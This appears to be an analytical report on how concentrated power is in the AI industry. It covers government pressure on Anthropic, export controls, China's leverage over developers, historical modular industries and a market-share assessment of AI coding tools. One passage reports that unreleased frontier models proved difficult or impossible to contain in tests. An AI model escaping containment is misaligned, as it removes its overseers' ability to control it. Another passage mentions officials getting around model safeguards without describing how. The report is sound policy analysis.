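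Refusal was expensive for Anthropic but not ruinous. It told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Even so, its revenue grew rapidly in the first half of the year, though it had the court's protection for about half that time. A start-up whose main customer was the military might not have survived the month it took to get that protection.

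### Export controls and procurement terms

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it supplies certain technology to foreigners. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed one to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge before the government relented in July.

The controls reached finished models in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and by that Friday the US government had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic told to shut down flagship AI models for foreign users* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled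 both models for everybody, so Americans whom the order did not cover also lost access.

Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to those concerns. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The government restored access for selected companies, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users of OpenAI's new model.

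Controls on chips can also govern what foreign companies do with machines they own. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop customers from getting round the controls by renting advanced chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. A cloud company in one of those countries needs the US government's permission to expand, even if it has dozens of customers and ample money.

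Procurement terms, the conditions a government sets as a buyer, bind only companies that want its business, but they can affect everyone else. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes a July 2025 order that told federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. Because developers save money by training one model for all their customers, the easiest way to satisfy the government may be to change the model that everybody uses. A developer can avoid this by making a separate version for the government at extra cost, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

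### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the White House said the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

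The accord creates no legally binding rules, so any of the six companies can legally withdraw. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message as "police yourselves". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the commitments legal force, and all six companies had seen what happened to Anthropic in February. To find out how voluntary the accord is, an assessor would need to see whether a company that declined part of it kept its licences and government contracts.

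### China's levers over its developers

China's government can stop an AI service before anyone uses it. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The content must reflect "core socialist values". The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to assist intelligence work.

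The state can also gain influence through ownership. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A stake that small would hardly change any index of concentration. Officials can also influence which suppliers developers choose. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The US government already restricted Nvidia's better chips, so a Chinese developer that wanted American hardware needed the approval of two governments.

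The two countries differ most in what a company can do after receiving a government order. Anthropic refused in public, sued in two courts and won in one. A Chinese company can sue a government agency too, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and open defiance would be far more dangerous. Disputes there are likely to end in private, so the lack of news about them is poor evidence that developers agree with the state. However, neither government can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

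### Whether many providers can refuse more than one

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. This supports the argument that having many suppliers doesn't disperse power. A government that needs only one supplier can keep asking until one agrees, and each company knows that a rival will take the contract if it refuses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated a threat.

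A sole provider would be harder to replace, but the government would also have more reason to seize control of it. Hegseth had already raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude. Because he had alternatives, he could drop the company instead. Having several providers also protects customers. When the June order disabled two models, everyone could still use OpenAI's or Google's. Employees of rival companies can also support the one that refuses, as staff at OpenAI and Google did in a brief to the appeals court.

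Whether separate providers can block a state's demand depends largely on whether the state needs one of them to agree or all of them. In a simple example, each provider has an even chance of refusing, whatever the others do.

| What the state wants | What would block it | Chance with one provider | Chance with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model for domestic surveillance | Every provider refuses | 50% | 3% |
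| Silence about a scandal on every assistant | At least one provider refuses | 50% | 97% |

So having many providers protects only weakly against the surveillance but strongly against the censorship. But the companies' decisions aren't really independent. If the state punishes the first company to refuse, and the chance that any other refuses falls to 10 per cent, the 97 per cent falls to about 41 per cent. A binding law with heavy penalties could reduce it to almost zero.

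Providers in different countries offer better protection, because one government's order doesn't bind them all. A hospital in Kenya that uses an American service and keeps a downloaded Chinese model as a spare could switch to the spare if the American government cut off the service. It would still need machines to run the spare on, and most of the good chips are subject to American export controls.

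### Models that stay inside the company

Everyone in these examples had access to a service, but a developer can also decline to offer its best model to anyone. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely, because the models have proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones.

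OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even when this costs it money. A company that withholds a dangerous model may be doing the right thing, but it would still be the only one with the model's abilities. This would not show up in any of the usual measures of concentration. A removal test gives zero because no outside service runs on the model.

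Mills describes a solution some people favour, in which companies keep their strongest models and sell outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics. These would be bounded services of the kind Drexler described. Suppose ten firms use a developer's public model to design drugs at $10 million per candidate, and the developer's internal model can do the same work for $4 million. If the developer starts selling candidates for $9 million, the ten firms will lose their customers. The developer can do this without raising the firms' prices, cutting them off or breaking a contract, and a backup supplier will help them only if it has an equally good model and is willing to sell access to it.

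Some parties could still refuse the developer. Its employees could decline to work on the model, and a cloud company could decline to renew the lease on the machines that run it. A government could demand access or order a halt, if it knew enough about the model to want to. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a scheme from August under which developers can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. Such a scheme is a poor way for a government to learn about a model that the company never intends to release, because that model would never reach the testing period.

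## Comparing with earlier modular technologies

An assessor can measure who controls AI services today but has to guess who will control them in ten years. Earlier industries that divided their products into standard parts can improve the guess, because we know how they turned out. But there are so many of these industries that people can find an accurate example to support either prediction, such as Windows for concentration and Linux for dispersal.

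### Choosing the cases

A fairer method is to write down the features that ought to matter, score a range of cases on them, and only then look at the outcomes. Four features seem likely to matter for AI services:

- a large fixed cost at some layer;
- one party's control of an interface that others need;
- how easily users can connect to several suppliers;
- a legal duty to connect rivals or serve all customers.

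| Case | Large fixed cost | Control of the interface | Using several suppliers | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC operating systems | Yes, counting the programs written for them | One company | Hard | Little before the antitrust cases |
| Web search | Yes, the index | Open web, but paid-for defaults | Easy | Little before 2025 |
| Email hosting | Moderate | Open standard | Easy, except for changing address | Little |
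| Cloud computing | Yes, data centres | Partly each cloud's own | Possible but costly | Some in Europe since 2025 |
| Container shipping | Yes, ships | Open standard | Easy | Competition law, with exemptions |
| Linux on servers | Shared among many contributors | Open | Easy | Licence requires sharing code |
| Home Wi-Fi | Low for router makers | Open standard | Easy | Promises to license patents |
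| Long-distance calls after 1984 | Yes, the network | Local telephone companies | Easy | Strong |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows that Microsoft won, which may bias the scores. Four yes-or-no features also allow sixteen combinations, so eight cases can't establish which feature matters most. The cases can still rule out some simple theories, such as the idea that an open standard is enough to disperse power.

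### The personal computer

IBM released its personal computer in August 1981, with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Microsoft kept the right to license that system to other manufacturers, and Compaq was soon selling a compatible machine. Kraemer (2008) describes how the modular design and standard interfaces let newcomers enter the industry by specialising in one part. The number of firms grew and computers became cheaper, but the assemblers kept little of the profit.

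*Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, by Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, traces the suppliers of a 2005 HP notebook. It retailed for $1,399, and HP paid about $856 for the parts, software and assembly. The paper also compares operating margins, the share of sales left after production costs, research and overheads. Microsoft's was 36.6 per cent, Intel's 31.1, HP's 4.0 and a typical assembler's 2.4. These figures cover whole companies, so HP's includes its printers, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

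The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*, from the government's case against Microsoft, explains how the company held more than 90 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the 1990s. People wanted Windows because it ran over 70,000 programs, and programmers wrote for Windows because people had it. Even a rival that could afford to write an operating system could not afford to pay for all the programs. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers to its own system, OS/2 Warp, which at its peak had about 2,500 programs and 10 per cent of the market. IBM gave up the contest in 1996.

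Microsoft's power may also have spread to the next layer, server operating systems. *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Limiting Interoperability* reports that Microsoft's share of that market rose from 20 per cent at the start of 1996 to nearly 60 per cent in 2001. The European Commission concluded that Microsoft had withheld information that rival servers needed to work well with Windows, although a good product could also explain part of the rise.

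Memory chips and disk drives were just as necessary to a PC, and memory factories cost billions of dollars. But one maker's memory could replace another's, so Samsung's margin was 9.4 per cent, and Fujitsu, which made the HP's disk drive, had a margin of 3.8 per cent. Some suppliers did not survive this competition. Elpida, a Japanese memory maker with a margin of 0.1 per cent in 2005, went bankrupt in 2012, and its American rival Micron bought it. Three companies now make most of the world's memory of this kind. High fixed costs can evidently reduce the number of suppliers even where nobody controls the interface, though this may take decades.

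Apple's iPod used similar parts, but Apple wrote the software itself. Its main chip came from PortalPlayer, a start-up that got 93 per cent of its sales from Apple's assemblers. Dedrick and colleagues estimate that Apple could replace any such supplier within one product revision, or about 18 months. Apple began replacing PortalPlayer in 2006, and Nvidia bought the company soon after. Although the iPod could not work without that chip, PortalPlayer had little power because Apple could switch to another chip, while PortalPlayer could not find a comparable customer.

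### Search and email

The European physics laboratory CERN put the web's basic software in the public domain in 1993, and anyone has been able to publish on the web since. Readers still needed help finding what was published. According to a federal court ruling of August 2024, Google handled about 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020. In 2021 it paid Apple and other companies $26.3 billion to be the default search engine. Google also received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together, and used them to improve its results.

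Changing search engine takes a few seconds, so this case is strong evidence against the view that easy switching is enough to protect people. Most users never switched from the default, and Google paid a great deal to be that default. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, discuss the litigation in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025). They argue that AI needs a forward-looking competition policy.

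Email has been an open standard since 1982, and a server in a spare room can in principle send mail to any other. Google reported 1.5 billion active Gmail users in 2018, about two in five of the world's email users by the market researcher Radicati's estimate. Hosting became concentrated largely because of spam. A company that handles more mail can filter it better, while messages from small, unfamiliar servers often land in the junk folder. In February 2024 Google began requiring anyone who sends Gmail users more than 5,000 messages a day to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. The rules are sensible, but a single host was able to impose them on senders worldwide.

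Customers can leave Gmail more easily if they own the domain name in their email address. A clinic with its own domain can change hosts over a weekend and keep every address. Someone whose address ends in gmail.com has to give a new one to the bank, the school and everybody else, even though both customers may be using the same software on the same machines.

### Cloud computing and container shipping

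Netflix finished moving its streaming service to Amazon's cloud in January 2016, having split its software into hundreds of small services. Few companies have divided their software more thoroughly, but nearly all of these services ran on Amazon's infrastructure.

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in 2025. Their share did not fall even as the market grew from $68 billion to $107 billion a quarter over those two years. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives a combined 67 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, but this figure may not be comparable with Synergy's.

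The three largest cloud providers held 29, 20 and 13 per cent of the market in late 2025, which together add 1,410 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. The other firms are small, so the whole market would probably stay below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Customers seem more tied to their providers than one would expect from that score. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched each year. Kubernetes, a free program that Google released in 2014, lets packaged software run on any cloud, but the software often depends on a database or security tool that only one cloud sells.

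Newcomers can still enter the market by specialising. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* describes how CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years. That made it one of the ten largest providers, with just over 1 per cent of the market.

The shipping container is even more modular than a piece of software. International standards from 1968 onwards fixed its dimensions, so a box fits any carrier's ship and any suitable crane or lorry. UNCTAD, the UN trade body, reports that the twenty largest carriers had 48 per cent of the world's container capacity in 1996 and 91 per cent in 2022. From 2017 until early 2025, most of the largest carriers belonged to three alliances, whose members carried boxes on one another's ships but sold the space separately.

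The reason is that larger ships cost less per box if they are full enough. Suppose a ship that carries 10,000 boxes costs $100,000 a day to run, or $10 a box when full, and one that carries 20,000 costs $150,000. The larger ship costs $7.50 a box when full but $15 when half empty. Two carriers with 10,000 boxes each can share the larger ship and pay $7.50 a box, which a carrier outside any alliance may struggle to match.

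An exporter can nevertheless give its next box to another carrier, which normally keeps prices down. In 2021 it did not, because demand surged, ports were congested and every carrier's ships were full. The consultancy Drewry's index of the price of moving a 40-foot container averaged about $1,400 in 2019 and passed $10,000 in September 2021. Prices had fallen most of the way back by 2023, which suggests that full ships mattered more than the alliances did. Even a perfectly standard interface is little help when every alternative is full, and AI customers face the same risk if there is no spare computing capacity.

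### Where supply stayed plural

In 1999 the court in the Microsoft case noted that Linux, a free operating system written largely by volunteers, had between ten and fifteen million users, most of whom ran it on servers. The court doubted that Linux would end Windows' dominance on PCs, and it was right. Linux did far better on servers, and all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers have run it since 2017. Organisations running servers often wrote their own programs or used free ones, so the 70,000 programs available for Windows mattered less to them.

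Linux users' power to refuse was tested in December 2020, when Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, announced that it would end support for CentOS Linux 8, a free version that many firms relied on, more than seven years early. By the end of June 2021, two independent projects, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, had released compatible replacements. They could do this because the licences let anyone rebuild the code, and a fairly small team could rebuild it without a data centre.

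But the same code can underlie a much more concentrated product. *How open is open enough?* (West, 2003) examines how Apple, IBM and Sun combined open software with proprietary parts. Google later did this on a larger scale with Android, which is built on Linux. Google controls the app store and related services that phone makers need in most countries outside China.

Home Wi-Fi is the other good case. Engineers published the first standard in 1997, and a laptop now works with a router from any of dozens of makers. Buyers who dislike their router can replace it for the price of a meal out. They gain nothing from having the same brand as their neighbours, and the maker has no continuing service to withdraw.

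The market for standardised wireless equipment appears more concentrated outside the home. When Hewlett Packard Enterprise tried to buy Juniper, the US Justice Department warned in January 2025 that the merged company and Cisco would have over 70 per cent of the American market for office wireless networks. It later settled the case. Office equipment comes with management software that works best, or only, with the same maker's devices. In mobile networks, a phone can connect to any maker's base station, but the connections inside the station have mostly been proprietary. Five suppliers have about 95 per cent of sales.

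### Baldwin and Clark's options, and who collects on them

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explained in *Design Rules* (2000) why industries divide products into modules. A module gives its owner an option, in the financial sense of a right without an obligation. Designers can try a new version of one part, keep it if it's better and otherwise stay with the old one.

Suppose a company redesigns a whole computer, and the change in value is as likely to be negative as positive, with a standard deviation of $100 million. If it keeps only improvements, it gains $40 million on average. If the computer is instead divided into 25 equal parts that designers can change independently, each redesign has a standard deviation of $20 million and is worth $8 million on average, so the 25 together are worth $200 million. In general, having n modules multiplies the value of the option to keep only improvements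 by √n, before counting the cost of dividing the system and testing the parts.

This is a strong argument for modular AI services, but it concerns the total value they create, not who captures it. In its summary of an interview with the pair, The Innovation Show writes that "someone will capture their value — whether or not it's you." Baldwin also applies the theory to AI, treating agents as modules that companies can use only after mapping how work passes between tasks.

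Later researchers have tried to identify who captures the value. A bottleneck is the component that limits how well the whole system works. Discussing a study by Douglas Hannah and Kathleen Eisenhardt, Clough explains that improving this component creates value for everyone, and that controlling it lets a firm capture value from the others. Baldwin calls a bottleneck strategic when one party has the only good solution and can decide who uses it. *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector* traces the shift of value in American computing from assemblers to makers of software and processors by comparing each segment's share of the industry's total stock-market value.

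So in general, power gathers at a layer that the rest of the system needs, that others cannot soon duplicate, and that somebody can close to others. Windows met all three conditions, but Wi-Fi routers and PC memory in 2005 did not, because buyers could turn to other makers. This is also why dividing the other layers more finely can help the owner of the bottleneck, which then bargains with many small firms instead of one large one.

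The car industry shows that using modules does not always shift power to suppliers. *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015) describes how carmakers themselves promoted modules and outsourcing between 1997 and 2007, partly imitating the computer industry. The risks and costs became apparent, and the carmakers remained dominant. They still had to make thousands of parts work together safely, and customers and courts held them responsible when a car failed. An AI company that accepts legal responsibility for a whole medical service might similarly keep more power than its model supplier, provided it can change models.

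Bottlenecks also move. Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, argues that a company benefits from owning every step when production follows a fixed series of steps. A single owner can fix the machine that is holding up the factory, then turn to the next slowest. Computing went the other way between 1985 and 1995, towards many specialised firms. AI currently has some of both, since its products are modular but chips, memory or electricity can each become the slowest step in its supply chain.

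### The telephone company that partly came back

Until 1984, AT&T ran most local and long-distance telephone service in the United States. *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026) notes that AT&T's laboratories produced the transistor and the laser, but that the company also held back competition in long-distance calls. AT&T handed its local networks to seven regional companies on 1 January 1984 under a settlement with the government.

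The settlement also required those companies to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms, so customers of AT&T's rivals no longer had to dial extra digits. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about 55 per cent ten years later. The local companies controlled an interface that everyone needed, but they had to open it and, at first, could not sell long-distance service themselves.

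Most of the seven regional companies later merged. After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 relaxed the old divisions, one of them, SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. It bought AT&T in 2005, took its name, and added BellSouth the next year. It then owned four of the original seven companies, including itself, and their former parent. Verizon had two more. In Brookings' *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler writes that the industries covered by the Act came to favour large firms that could bundle services and use profits from one to subsidise another. Meanwhile, the FCC went from regulating monopolies to settling disputes between competitors.

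The new AT&T never regained the old monopoly, because mobile and cable companies had built their own networks. The break-up brought perhaps twenty years of wider competition.

### Railways and Wheeler's warning about a bust

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI crash, like past railway crashes, could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. America had three railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). In the largest boom, spending reached $400 million a year, nearly 5 per cent of the economy. Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. Britain's railway boom collapsed in 1847 and also ended in a few large regional monopolies.

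A hypothetical railway shows the mechanism. It costs $10 million to build, $8 million of which the company borrows at 6 per cent. The line earns $300,000 a year before interest, but the interest is $480,000, so the company fails. Someone who then buys the line for $4 million, all borrowed at the same rate, pays $240,000 a year in interest and makes a profit. The trains keep running, but the line now belongs to someone who still had money or credit when others had none.

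The history fits this only loosely. The seven groups took shape about thirty years after the panic of 1873, and other motives, such as ending price wars, played a part. The AI companies most likely to buy failed rivals may also be less financially secure than before. Fortune notes that until recently investors were reassured because large technology companies were paying for much of the boom out of profits. A hyperscaler with heavy debts would be less eager to buy failed rivals.

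Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, uses the same events to make a different argument. Railway investors lost money, but farmers in Iowa gained, because the railways charged by weight and distance and the farmers kept the value of access to the Chicago market. The railways could not see which farms did best and rarely ran farms themselves. AI suppliers can see which uses of their models are growing and sell competing products, and no regulator caps their prices. Kshirsagar therefore fears that AI suppliers could keep much more of the gain than the railways did.

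That point is about income, and farmers had less bargaining power than it suggests. Many prospered with only one railway within reach, and could not have refused its terms. Congress outlawed unreasonable rates in 1887, but the law took almost two decades to become effective.

Kshirsagar also expects an AI bust to leave little for newcomers to buy. Railroad track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, but he expects AI chips to stay useful for only one to three years and thinks two-year-old H100s would be nearly worthless after a crash. This seems too pessimistic, since Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and its five-year lease on Google-designed chips suggest that older chips keep some value, though it signed both deals while demand was booming. A newcomer that could pay for new processors could also buy buildings and power connections cheaply, and these would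 outlast any chips.

### How far AI resembles these cases

AI models resemble Windows less than AI assistants do, because models have little network effect and a developer can often replace one after some rewriting and testing. AI agents can do some of that work, which lowers the kind of barrier that defeated OS/2. An assistant with thousands of apps built only for it would be much more like Windows, especially if users also kept their accounts and history there.

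Rapid obsolescence both helps and hinders rivals. Microsoft made each version of Windows run the old programs, so its advantage carried over from one decade to the next. An AI model may lose its lead in months, which gives rivals repeated chances to get ahead, as some labs did when they overtook GPT-4. But rivals also have to pay for another model each time, which favours companies with plenty of money.

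*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) argues that the AI industry is highly innovative despite having few firms, and that the prospect of monopoly profits can be essential to innovation. Breaking up market power might therefore raise prices and reduce quality in the long run. The argument draws on work by the Nobel-winning economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Aghion's later research, however, found that competition can also encourage innovation when rivals are closely matched, as the leading labs seem to be.

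Railways and shipping have no equivalent to copyable weights, the trained parameters of a model. Millions of people can run the same open-weight model at once, as they can run Linux. But the volunteers who replaced CentOS had the source code and could keep improving it at modest cost, while people who download a model usually cannot train its successor.

An AI bust could differ from a railway bust because model weights can be copied. A failed lab's creditors could sell the same weights to four buyers, while a railway's creditors could sell a line only once. But the lab's creditors might still prefer a single buyer. In the earlier Cournot example, with a market size of $100 billion, four owners with no other competitors would earn a total of $16 billion before fixed costs. A sole owner would earn $25 billion, so a buyer who wanted to be that owner could outbid the other three combined.

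## A worked assessment of AI coding tools

An AI coding tool writes and changes software on a programmer's instructions. The simplest kind suggests the next line. Newer tools, called coding agents, read a whole project, edit its files, run the tests and try again when something fails. By September 2026 businesses were spending $34.0 billion a year on AI for coding, more than on any other AI application, according to Menlo Ventures. The market for these tools is a good place to try out the whole method because it has many tools, plenty of data, and two cases in which a model developer moved to cut off a well-known tool.

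### Tools, owners and suppliers

OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026) covers 36 tools, including OpenChamber's own. Some are only interfaces to someone else's agent, so there are fewer than 36 independent choices. The table lists the most widely used tools and those made by Cognition, a start-up discussed later.

| Tool | Owner | Models it uses | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude | Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others |
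| Codex | OpenAI | GPT | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | GPT, Claude, Gemini and others | Microsoft and the model suppliers |
| Cursor | SpaceX, since August 2026 | Its own Composer, Grok, Claude, and GPT until OpenAI's cut-off | SpaceX for training Composer; otherwise largely unknown |
| Devin and Windsurf | Cognition | Its own models and several developers' | Largely unknown |
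| Antigravity | Google | Mainly Gemini | Google |
| JetBrains AI | JetBrains | Several developers' | Largely unknown |
| OpenCode | An open-source project | Whichever the user connects | Depends on the model |

An assessor can score the tools fairly well and the models roughly. A score for the cloud providers would be guesswork, since Anthropic and OpenAI each use several companies' machines and outsiders can't tell how much coding work runs on each company's.

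### Scoring the tools

Claude Code and Codex together take $24.0 billion, or about 70 per cent of spending, according to Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, which reports Menlo Ventures' figures. To divide that between them, an assessor can use Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, which put Claude Code's annual revenue at $2.5 billion in February 2026 and Codex's at $1 billion in January. If the ratio still holds, Claude Code has about 50 per cent of the market and Codex 20. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) puts Cursor's annual revenue at roughly $4 billion, which would be another 12 per cent. The HHI for these three is

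50² + 20² + 12² = 2,500 + 400 + 144 = 3,044

The other 18 per cent adds almost nothing if many small firms share it. If no other firm is larger than Cursor, that 18 per cent adds at most 12² + 6², or 180. The score is therefore between about 3,040 and 3,220, well above the American threshold of 1,800. Even if Claude Code and Codex had 35 per cent each, their shares alone would add 2,450 points.

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it's worth comparing its total with another firm's. The research firm Gartner, in *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*, estimated the market at $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year in April. Either spending more than tripled in five months or the two firms count different things. If Menlo's figure for the two labs is too high, Cursor's share is larger than 12 per cent and the labs' share is smaller.

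The market looks much less concentrated when measured by users. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. At work, 39 per cent used Claude Code, 21 per cent Copilot, 16 per cent Codex, 12 per cent Cursor, 9 per cent JetBrains' own tools, 7 per cent OpenCode and 6 per cent Antigravity. These figures add up to 110 because some developers use several tools, and rescaling them to 100 gives an HHI of about 2,090. If smaller, unlisted tools added another 20 points to the total, the HHI would fall to about 1,500, below the threshold. JetBrains sells some of these tools, but four rivals rank ahead of them in its survey.

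The two measures differ partly because the survey counts light and heavy users equally, while heavy users account for much of the spending. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) notes that businesses in Menlo's survey spent an average of about 2.5 times what they had planned on AI, while the median was only 1.2 times.

Amplifying counts code that agents have left on the public part of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. By that measure, Claude Code has 83 per cent of the output, which alone gives an HHI of almost 6,900. But Claude Code adds its name to its code by default, while Codex leaves no public mark when it runs on a programmer's own computer, and most code written with Cursor appears under the programmer's name.

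The unit also matters, because the same website can show a near-monopoly in commits and a close race in pull requests. A commit is a saved change, while a pull request is a request for a project to accept a finished piece of work. Claude Code makes about 45 commits for each pull request it opens. Among pull requests opened by six leading agents, Codex leads with 39 per cent, Claude Code has 32 per cent and the HHI is about 2,830. Spending seems the best basis for this assessment, because it doesn't depend on whether a tool signs its work.

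### Scoring the models

Claude Code runs on Claude and Codex on OpenAI's models, which settles 70 per cent of the spending. The other 30 per cent goes to tools that mostly use several models. Suppose they choose models as businesses in general do when they buy access directly. Anthropic has 55 per cent of that spending, OpenAI 31 and Google 9, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. Anthropic's total is then 50 + 0.3 × 55, or 66.5 per cent, OpenAI's is 29.3 and Google's is 2.7. The HHI is

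66.5² + 29.3² + 2.7² ≈ 5,290

The assessor can set a lower limit by assuming that the other tools use many small model suppliers, and an upper limit by assuming that they all use Claude.

| Claude Code and Codex shares | HHI for tools | HHI for models, lower limit | Middle estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 35% | 2,590 | 2,450 | 4,620 | 5,450 |
| 50% and 20% | 3,040 | 2,900 | 5,290 | 6,800 |
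| 58% and 12% | 3,650 | 3,510 | 6,010 | 7,890 |

Models are probably more concentrated than tools, but the lower limits leave this uncertain. The middle estimates may be too high, since Cursor uses its own model for some of its work. A breakdown of Cursor's traffic by model would narrow the range more than another survey of programmers.

### When a supplier sells a rival tool

In *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup*, Au Yeung (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that in 2025 Cursor was losing money and relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were competing with it for programmers. Palazzolo adds in *The Power of Defaults* that toolmakers were suffering because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their model prices steady instead of cutting them.

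A developer can put pressure on a toolmaker without raising any price, by selling its own tool for less than the toolmaker pays for the model. Suppose a programmer uses 10 million tokens of input and 1 million of output in a month, for which a toolmaker pays Anthropic $75 at the list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 ($5 and $25 per million). If Anthropic sells its own tool for a flat $60 a month, a toolmaker that matches the offer loses $15 before paying any staff. Anthropic pays only for the computing, which may cost it far less than $75. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) names the labs' cheap flat-rate plans as one reason Cursor had little freedom to set its prices.

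Menlo Ventures is more optimistic, noting that spending on tools made outside the labs grew 2.9-fold in a year, to about $10 billion. But its figures also imply that these toolmakers' market share fell from nearly 80 per cent to 30. The fall doesn't prove that the labs competed unfairly, because Claude Code and Codex also became much better that year. To tell whether they did, an assessor would need to know what the labs charge toolmakers and what the same work costs inside the labs' own products.

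### Windsurf and Cursor lose a supplier

In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, a coding tool, for about $3 billion. Windsurf did not get direct access to Anthropic's Claude 4 models when they came out in May. In early June its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for older Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve what it had for lasting partners.

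Windsurf bought some Claude capacity through other companies, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. It stayed in business, but not as an independent company. OpenAI's planned purchase fell through in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire Mohan and some of the researchers, and Cognition bought what was left. Windsurf got Claude back under its new owner. The cut-off probably weakened Windsurf's position, but it can't explain why the company lost its independence, because Windsurf was already for sale.

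In April 2026 SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day and withheld its future models in the meantime.

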